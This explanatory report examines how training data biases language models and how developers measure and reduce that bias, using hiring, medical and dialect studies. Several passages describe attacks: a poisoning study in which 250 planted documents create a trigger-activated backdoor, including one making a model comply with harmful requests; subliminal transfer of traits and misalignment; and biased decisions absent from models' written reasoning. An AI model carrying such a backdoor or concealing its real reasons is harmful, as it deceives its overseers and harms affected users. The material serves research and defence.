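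How much the remaining risk matters depends on the number of attacks and the damage each success can do. Suppose a company's agents read a million outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack. If 0.2 per cent of those 100 daily attacks worked, one would succeed about every five days. If attackers found and shared a method that worked half the time, 50 would succeed every day until someone fixed the weakness. The company could tolerate either rate if the agents only sorted newsletters, but neither if they could transfer money.

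The evidence therefore favours containment for any action that would cause serious or irreversible harm, with training and classifiers to reduce how often containment is needed. Training matters more where containment can't help, such as in keeping a planted sentence from distorting a summary. For the assistant that handles an accountant's emails, the operator could let it send invoices to an address the user has already approved, require it to ask her about any new address, and give it no access to her bank password.

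## Trace how training data skews behaviour

Pretraining teaches a language model how often words occur together, so the model also learns the stereotypes its data repeats and knows little about the people the data leaves out. Defences against adversarial inputs can't correct these biases, because the model learned them from ordinary text. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found such biases in generated CVs, hiring advice and medical recommendations, including in a model that passed standard bias tests. People can also skew training data deliberately, and a model can sometimes acquire a bias by training on another model's harmless-looking output.

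### Why a model repeats the frequencies in its data

As in distillation, each token in the training text adds −ln q to the loss, where q is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text contains many sentences that begin "The engineer said that", and 90 per cent of them continue with "he" and 10 per cent with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average loss is

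loss = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of "he" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |

The loss is lowest when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. A model that gave the two words equal probability would have a higher loss, so training pushes a model towards the frequency in the text, whether or not 90 per cent of real engineers are men.

The output also depends on how the software picks each token. If it samples according to the probabilities, about 900 of 1,000 generated sentences will contain "he", compared with all 1,000 if it always picks the most likely token. Many services use a low temperature, which gives a result in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share of "he" to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent.

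Ranking has the same effect on decisions. If a model scores men slightly higher than equally qualified women, and a company always interviews the applicant with the higher score, the man gets the interview every time, however small the difference in scores.

A real model uses the whole context, so a name or an earlier sentence can change the probabilities, and fine-tuning changes them again. A developer can therefore use the frequencies in the training text to predict the likely direction of a model's bias, but not its answer in each case.

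### Five sources of skew

Some people and languages hardly appear in the data. By OpenAI's count, about 93 per cent of the words in the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, were English. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* reports that web data over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, cite research showing that Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male. A model may therefore learn about women largely from text written by men.

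Text can also mention a group often and still describe it misleadingly. Guilbeault and colleagues found that online media present women as younger than men, a difference that US census data on the workforce don't support. Adding more text of the same kind would repeat this association rather than correct it.

Fine-tuning adds the preferences of the people who rate the model's answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to about 1,500 survey questions with those of the American public. The answers of models fine-tuned on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of these models expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, although the public was divided, which shows how far a model can exaggerate a majority view. The raters may not have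 caused the whole shift, since developers change other things during fine-tuning.

Filters meant to remove offensive material can also remove particular groups' writing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 per cent in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how these groups write and talk about themselves.

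A growing share of training text comes from other models. Student models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 copied its confident style without its accuracy. Repeated copying can also make a majority larger. If half of the sentences about engineers in the next training set come from a model that always writes "he", the share using "he" rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and another round raises it to 97.5 per cent. Models' own preferences might also help such text spread. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models choosing between comparable items favoured those described in a model's prose more often than people did. The experiment didn't test the models' training data, so it doesn't show where the preference came from.

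### Younger women in generated CVs

Age is a good way to test a stereotype because researchers can check it against records, unlike a trait such as warmth. Guilbeault and colleagues analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. In every collection, women appeared younger than men. Among celebrities whose real ages the team knew, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. The gap in Google's pictures of occupations was widest for jobs with high status and pay.

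Language models contained the same association. Using the internal representations of GPT-2 Large, an early open model from OpenAI, the team placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales, female to male and young to old. The scales had a correlation of 0.87, so categories that leaned male usually leaned old. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

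In June 2024, the team had GPT-4o mini, a model then used in ChatGPT, write 34,560 CVs. It wrote 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names, half women's and half men's. The team had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The CVs with women's names described people who were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those in the CVs with men's names.

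The model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It gave slightly higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men slightly more than women. Each year of age added about 0.04 points, so the average age gap of 1.6 years accounts for less than a tenth of a point. For men, each year added a further 0.04 points, which comes to 1.2 points over 30 years and could decide a place on a close shortlist. Among young applicants, the model scored women above men.

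The model was judging people it had invented, and it had given the women less experience, so these scores don't show how it would treat two real applicants with identical records. The more immediate risk is that a woman who asks a chatbot to draft her CV may get one that makes her look more junior than she is.

Guilbeault and colleagues show that the web and the models share a bias, but they do not prove how it passed between them, because they did not train one model on skewed data and another on corrected data. People may also pass the bias on, by absorbing it from the web and then writing text that becomes training data. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who searched for a picture of an occupation and found a woman guessed an age for people in that job that was 5.5 years lower than the guess of those who found a man.

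### Unbiased answers, biased choices

A model can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it directly and still apply it in a decision. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning the speaker's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

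In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in tests with names and word lists. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several existing bias tests. In one, the questions didn't contain enough information to say which person had done something, and 98 per cent of the time GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

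The team then adapted a psychological test of associations. In one version, the model has to write "black" or "white" beside each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. In another, it sorted school subjects between "boy" and "girl", assigning five of the seven sciences to "boy" and two to "girl". Bai and colleagues describe this as "250% more likely", but five is only 150% more than two.

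In a third test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two people, such as a married couple called Julia and Ben, and then had to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When the options were an executive job and a secretarial one, it more often recommended the applicant with a white-sounding name for the executive job.

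Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes and biased decisions for the same number. The decisions were less biased than the associations. The models refused about 20 per cent of the decision tests and none of the word-association tests, so safety training had some effect. Not every result disadvantaged a minority; the models favoured gay candidates, for instance.

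The word test has a weakness, because "black" also appears in phrases unrelated to race, such as "black mood". Bai and colleagues found less negativity towards African names than towards the word itself, which suggests that its other meanings explain part of the result. Those meanings can't explain the hiring decisions, where the models saw people's names. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 was less biased when it judged people one at a time than when it had to choose between them. A company that tests a hiring model on single applications may therefore miss a bias that appears when the model ranks them.

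Bai and colleagues ran their tests between December 2023 and May 2024, and developers have since replaced those models, but the problem has appeared in later tests and other settings. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) compared standard German with seven regional dialects. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. The bias was worse when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the model had to infer it, so safety training hadn't taught these models to avoid this prejudice even when the dialect was named.

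Models' medical advice can also depend on irrelevant personal details. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no description of the patient's background and the others with different descriptions. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. A patient's circumstances can sometimes change good medical advice, but a high income doesn't make a scan more necessary. Models also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

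Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can develop new social biases after training, while they make decisions. For example, an agent that hires repeatedly might do well by chance with its first few choices from one group, then stop trying candidates from other groups. This could happen even with perfectly balanced training data, so checking the data alone isn't enough.

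### A backdoor from 250 documents

Someone who wants to skew a model can put material where its developer will collect it. Researchers long assumed that poisoning a model this way required control of a certain percentage of its training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

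Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in all.

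The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

More clean data didn't protect the larger models, probably because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents. Gibberish therefore followed it every time, however much other text the model was trained on. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

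A stereotype about a common subject would be harder to plant because the data already contains more text about that subject. If the data contains 10,000 sentences about engineers and 90 per cent say "he", a poisoner needs to add 8,000 sentences with "she" to reduce that share to half. If it contains only ten such sentences in the same proportions, eight are enough. By this reasoning, a small company or an obscure event is an easier target than a large social group. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples taught a model to treat chosen phrases as negative.

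The team obtained similar results with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and another made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the second case, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The main experiment used a simple behaviour that is easy to measure. Nobody knows whether a subtler one, such as recommending a particular product or sabotaging code, would need more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the claim that attacks become easier as models grow is an extrapolation beyond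 that size.

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, a step the experiment skipped by adding them directly to the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia before developers copied it. That figure is an upper limit, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents would have to alter far less.

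### Did pro-Kremlin websites bias chatbots?

The best-known alleged case of planted bias concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republish Russian propaganda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots. They asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and 33 per cent of the answers repeated the false story. According to The Decoder, 48 per cent of answers identified the story as disinformation and 18 per cent gave no clear verdict.

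*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a reply in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support the false claim. The paper also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

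They attribute most of the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions, and none in answers about widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That argument is weaker than the numbers behind it. A propagandist who understood data voids would choose obscure topics, because a few articles can dominate them. The pattern is therefore consistent with both deliberate manipulation and a lack of good sources. Lawfare argues that both occur. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), also describes data voids as a possible target for hostile states.

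Neither test shows that Pravda changed what a model learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, and a model that finds a false article while answering can repeat it even if its training data was clean. Sadeghi and Blachez say the network targets the material chatbots retrieve. To test for an effect on training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

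The articles could still reach training data through Wikipedia, which developers often train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. So far, the evidence shows only that chatbots sometimes repeat Pravda's claims, mostly on obscure subjects. How often this happens to ordinary users is unknown, because both teams chose questions that were likely to produce problematic answers.

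### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also carry a skew that even a careful reader would not notice, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists becomes more likely to say that its favourite animal is the cat.

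This can happen because the same weights affect many behaviours. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its number lists depend on w₁ + 2w₂ while its preference for cats depends on w₁ + w₂. The teacher starts as an identical copy of the student, and its new trait amounts to raising both weights by 0.1. Its output on number lists rises by 0.3. The student now takes one training step towards that output, and each weight changes in proportion to its influence on the number lists. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are

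w₁: 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03

w₂: 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06

The student's preference for cats rises by 0.09, although it trained only on numbers. More generally, let J describe how the outputs change with each weight, Δ the teacher's change and η the step size. For small changes and a squared-error loss, the student moves by ηJᵀJΔ, and

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. This doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer, and real students train on filtered text rather than directly on the teacher's outputs. But it explains why transfer in the original experiments depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The same change might not produce the trait in a student that started with different weights.

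Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a preference for owls doesn't pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, using preferences for three animals. A Qwen student named cats in 2.0 per cent of answers before training on lists from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, and in 1.2 per cent afterwards. The other tests also showed no transfer.

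The condition may not be absolute. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teacher and student don't need the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, which may partly explain the difference. Using a teacher from an unrelated family probably lowers the risk, but a company shouldn't assume it is zero.

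Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without it.

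Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that the usual method, instructing the teacher with a prompt, worked on only one of four models. When they changed the teacher's internal numbers directly, traits passed to all four students, even when they trained all the weights. This counts against the claim that the effect is only an artifact of LoRA. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result, but the effect's strength varied with the trait, task and model. One model, Ministral, didn't show the effect at all.

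*Beyond Owls* reports that new abilities and backdoors can pass to a student in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. Morgulis and Hewitt cite work in which students also became somewhat more misaligned, meaning more inclined to act against their developers' intentions. The risk is greatest for a developer that trains a new model on the output of a closely related one, which is a common way to make smaller versions. Removing offensive or suspicious text from that output wouldn't remove the trait, so the developer also needs to know which model generated the data and whether that model had a fault.

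## Measure and reduce bias from training data

Knowing where training data came from isn't enough for a developer to know whether its model will treat two applicants with the same record equally. The developer has to test the model's decisions, preferably in the setting where a company will use them. These tests need more cases than most people expect, and the easiest remedy, instructing the model to be fair, has failed in more realistic tests. People also disagree about what an unbiased model would do, and the US government has written its own definition into federal contracts.

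### Start from the decision

"Bias" is too vague to test, so a company should first write down which decision the model makes or influences, whom it affects and what harm a wrong decision does. For a recruiter, the decision might be whether to interview an applicant, and the harm might be that a qualified person misses an interview because of race or sex.

How a company measures bias should depend on how the model is used. If a chatbot drafts CVs, the company should compare the experience and dates it invents for men and women. If a filter removes abusive comments, the company should count how often it removes harmless ones that mention gay people or Muslims.

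### Fairness criteria that can't all hold

The company then needs a fairness criterion, and several reasonable ones conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B, so the groups' base rates are 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, the model selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
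|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 89% | 67% |

The model has equal error rates because a qualified person's chance of being selected is the same in both groups, as is an unqualified person's. But its selection rates and precision differ between the groups. To raise group B's selection rate to 45 per cent, the company would have to select 21 more people, of whom at most four would be qualified. Precision in group B would fall to 44 per cent or less.

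The conflict would remain even with a better model. Precision depends on the base rate, as did the share of distillers among flagged accounts. If error rates are equal across groups and the model selects any unqualified applicants, the group with the higher base rate has the higher precision. A perfect model would have equal error rates and equal precision, but it would select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other.

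The base rates may be wrong. If "qualified" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers underrated group B, the true gap is smaller than the table shows. A company should find out who assigned such labels before it relies on error rates or precision.

Another criterion, equal treatment, requires that the decision stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. It is easier to test because nobody has to know who is qualified. A model that meets it can still select 45 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other, or penalise career breaks, which might put many mothers at a disadvantage. An employer could reasonably require equal treatment before release and then monitor selection and error rates among real applicants.

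### Build pairs and run them in the real task

The company tests equal treatment by copying real inputs and changing only the attribute. Karvonen and Marks changed the names on 111 real information technology CVs to signal race and sex (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). The names should otherwise be comparable, because a rare or old-fashioned name can also suggest age or class.

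The test is still needed when names are removed. Karvonen and Marks also added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, and the models favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had chosen colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but they accept that a college's name can signal prestige as well as race.

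The test should use the same system prompt, documents, settings and answer format as the finished product, since small differences can change the result. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture to the task, a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in the interview rates of three commercial models. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

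The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Bai and colleagues had found that models more often recommended applicants with white-sounding names for executive jobs. The findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed, but they show that tests should measure gaps in both directions.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model selects 30 per cent of one group and 28 per cent of another. With independent samples, the number of people needed in each group is

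n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.28, this comes to 7.84 × 0.4116 / 0.0004, or roughly 8,000 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large would require about four times as many people.

Pairs can need far fewer cases because the two versions of a CV share everything else, so differences between applicants cancel out. Only the pairs in which the model decides differently count towards the gap. If d is their share, the number of pairs needed is approximately

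n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose only the first version gets an interview in 4 per cent of pairs, and only the second in 2 per cent. Then d is 0.06 and the company needs about 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 runs instead of 16,000. If the model's decisions on the two versions differed as often as its decisions on two unrelated applicants, d would be 0.412 and the formula would again give about 8,000. Randomness in the model's answers also raises d, and so the number of pairs needed, because it makes some decisions differ by chance.

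A report should give a confidence interval as well as the gap. For 1,200 pairs with these results, the gap is 2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4. For 200 pairs with the same percentages, the interval is from −1.4 to 5.4. The smaller test would show "no significant difference", even though its data are compatible with a gap of 5 points.

Two common mistakes make results look more certain than they are. Running the same 100 CVs fifty times gives 5,000 results but still tests only 100 CVs, which may not resemble those of the people who will apply. Testing many attributes also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, a completely fair model has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

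### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers often report results on question-answering benchmarks. A well-known example is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which contains multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. One version of each question leaves out who did something, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Another version includes that information, and the correct answer may go against a stereotype. Such a benchmark is inexpensive to run, covers many groups and allows comparisons between models.

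Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used an older kind of test in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, one with no "can't tell" option. Forcing a choice can reveal a bias that doesn't show when a model can decline to answer. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. Across 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities, the model they tested tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones.

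Real tasks often require a choice; a model that ranks CVs, for example, can't answer that it doesn't know. GPT-4 almost always declined to guess when a test allowed it, but its choices between applicants were still biased.

The benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. Dodge and colleagues searched the C4 collection of web text for the test inputs of several language benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, between less than 2 per cent and more than 50 per cent of the inputs appeared word for word. Any published bias test can also end up in training data.

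A good benchmark score therefore shows only that the model handles questions of that kind, while a bad one is a reason to investigate. Audits of real tasks also have gaps. Karvonen and Marks's audits mostly lacked detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with white applicants and male with female applicants. A buyer could use benchmarks to rule out weak models, then audit the rest on its own task.

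### Documenting and filtering the data

The earliest remedy is to record what the training data contains. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text came from, what it says and what the filters removed. When they did this for C4, they estimated that 51.3 per cent of its pages were hosted in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. Pages are not always hosted in their author's country, but that cannot fully explain such a large difference.

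The researchers also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned each ethnicity. Near "Jewish", 73.2 per cent were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab", which matches the direction of the model's answers. The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so a developer might reduce the gap by choosing different sources. But the researchers didn't train a model on a different mix, so the match doesn't prove that the text caused the bias.

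Filtering can make bias worse, as C4's blocklist did by removing so much African American English. The blocklist also served its purpose poorly. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. In a small sample the researchers read themselves, 36 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The researchers advise against using blocklists at all.

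Some later datasets use different filters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that screens web addresses before text extraction. It rejects 4.6 million listed domains and scores other addresses by the words they contain. A medical page that uses a banned word can now pass if its address looks harmless, but a health site for gay men might still be rejected for a word in its address. A developer would have to repeat the count by dialect and subject to learn whether the newer filter is fairer.

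### Rebalancing and fine-tuning

Developers have also tried to correct a model before companies adapt it, hoping that every product built on it would benefit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to detect toxic comments.

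In one study, weakening a pretrained model's associations between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning hardly changed the finished classifier. It still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she". Even replacing the pretrained weights with random ones left much the same pattern of bias after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning data explained most of the differences. If "she" was 10 per cent more common in an occupation's biographies, the classifier's recognition of women relative to men was 6.5 per cent higher. Including equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for each occupation barely helped. The gaps before and after rebalancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues suggest that the counts are a proxy for the contexts in which the words appear, which are harder to change.

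Removing every comment that mentioned a group worked only for a model with no pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because the word often appeared as an insult in its pretraining data. Rebalancing a small dataset may therefore not undo what a model learned from a huge one.

Fine-tuning can still help if its objective includes reducing bias. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned models this way, then fine-tuned them again for other tasks without special measures. It reports that the approach was effective on tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results because it shows fine-tuning overwriting earlier biases. The title of a later study on the same question, *Downstream bias mitigation is all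 you need* (2024), is consistent with their view.

These experiments used classifiers, but many companies now use a general chat model without fine-tuning it. These companies depend on the developer's training, which has made models' statements about Black people more positive without removing the models' bias against African American English.

### Instructions in the prompt

A company that can't retrain a model can instruct it not to discriminate. All the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks included one of four versions of such an instruction. The shortest mentioned discrimination law, and the most detailed set out principles of fair hiring. In simple tests, with little more than a CV and a question, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups, as earlier studies had found.

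The instructions failed once the task included details about the employer. Adding information about Meta widened the racial gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points under the same instructions. Some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour some applicants. Karvonen and Marks removed every such phrase, but gaps of similar size remained. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details from General Motors and Palantir. Nobody has fully explained why the extra context matters so much.

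Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, so a company may as well include one. But no software enforces it, so the company has to run its audit with the instruction in place and repeat the audit when it changes the rest of the prompt.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Someone with access to a model's weights can instead try to remove the information about race or sex while the model is working. As it reads a CV, each layer represents the text as lists of numbers, or vectors. Karvonen and Marks ran the model on simple invented cases that differed in race or sex and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u. They scaled it so that numbers that vary a lot wouldn't dominate, and set its length to 1. Every vector v then becomes

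v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and their averages are (3, 5) for white-sounding names and (1, 5) for Black-sounding ones. The averages differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and b is 2. A CV represented as (3.4, 7) becomes (2, 7). Every other CV also gets a 2 in the first position, so the model can no longer use that number to tell the groups apart. The second number, which might reflect experience, stays the same.

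Karvonen and Marks applied this edit in every layer of four open models. In the realistic hiring tests, it reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1 point. It also worked when only an applicant's college suggested their race, even though the directions came from a different set of cases. Steed and colleagues found that changes made before fine-tuning had little effect, but this edit stayed active while the model made its decisions.

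Setting the position along u to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalised poorly to prompts with a different layout.

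A customer can't make this edit through an ordinary API, so for a closed model the provider would have to offer it. The edit also removes only what lies along the chosen directions, and someone has to find a direction for each attribute. The edit would be a poor choice for a medical assistant, because a patient's sex can affect which treatment is right.

### Monitoring decisions after release

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to monitor it for bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or sex in other models' explanations. A reviewer who saw one application at a time would have found a plausible reason for each rejection.

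Monitoring should therefore compare outcomes, but real applicants don't come in matched pairs. An employer with 500 applicants a year from each group would need 16 years to collect the 8,000 per group required to detect a 2-point gap in selection rates. In one year it could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points or more. A gap might also come from differences between the applicants rather than from the system. To separate these explanations, the employer can periodically change the names on recent applications and rerun them through the live system, without acting on the results.

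Users' complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, though only after the harm has occurred. In February 2024, complaints led Google to suspend its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people, three weeks after the feature's release (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). A job applicant who never gets an interview is much less likely to complain, because she can't see how other applicants were treated.

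### What would an unbiased model do?

Even if bias could be measured perfectly, people would still disagree about the goal. Some want equal outcomes, because the records a model evaluates may already reflect unfair treatment. If managers have long promoted one group less often, a model that scores equal CVs equally will pass that disadvantage on. A foundation model can also do this at thousands of employers at once, so an applicant who could escape a prejudiced manager by applying elsewhere may meet the same model at the next company.

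Supporters of equal treatment object that equalising outcomes usually means treating individuals differently because of their group. They want the model to judge each person on their own record, a rule that applicants can understand and auditors can test with pairs. By this standard, the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are bias, even though they favoured groups that have often faced discrimination. Someone who prefers equal outcomes might welcome gaps in that direction, but nobody had decided how large these should be, and they changed with the wording of the task.

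Accuracy is the best standard for factual questions. A doctor needs the real rates of a disease, and an economist needs the real share of women among engineers, even if the figures are unwelcome. But training text is not a reliable record of the world. Online content, for example, shows a false age gap between men and women. An accurate average also doesn't determine what is true in an individual case, and when a user asks for a picture of "a nurse", no fact determines the nurse's sex.

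The argument for political neutrality is that many people with different views use the same few models. Fine-tuning can give a model a strong slant, and one fine-tuned model almost always approved of President Biden. Voters can reasonably object if a handful of companies can push millions of conversations in one direction. But treating both sides alike can mislead people when the evidence favours one side, and people disagree about which questions are political.

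### Gemini's pictures of people

A developer that applies one of these goals to every request can anger users, as Google did with Gemini. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over the tool's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusals to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

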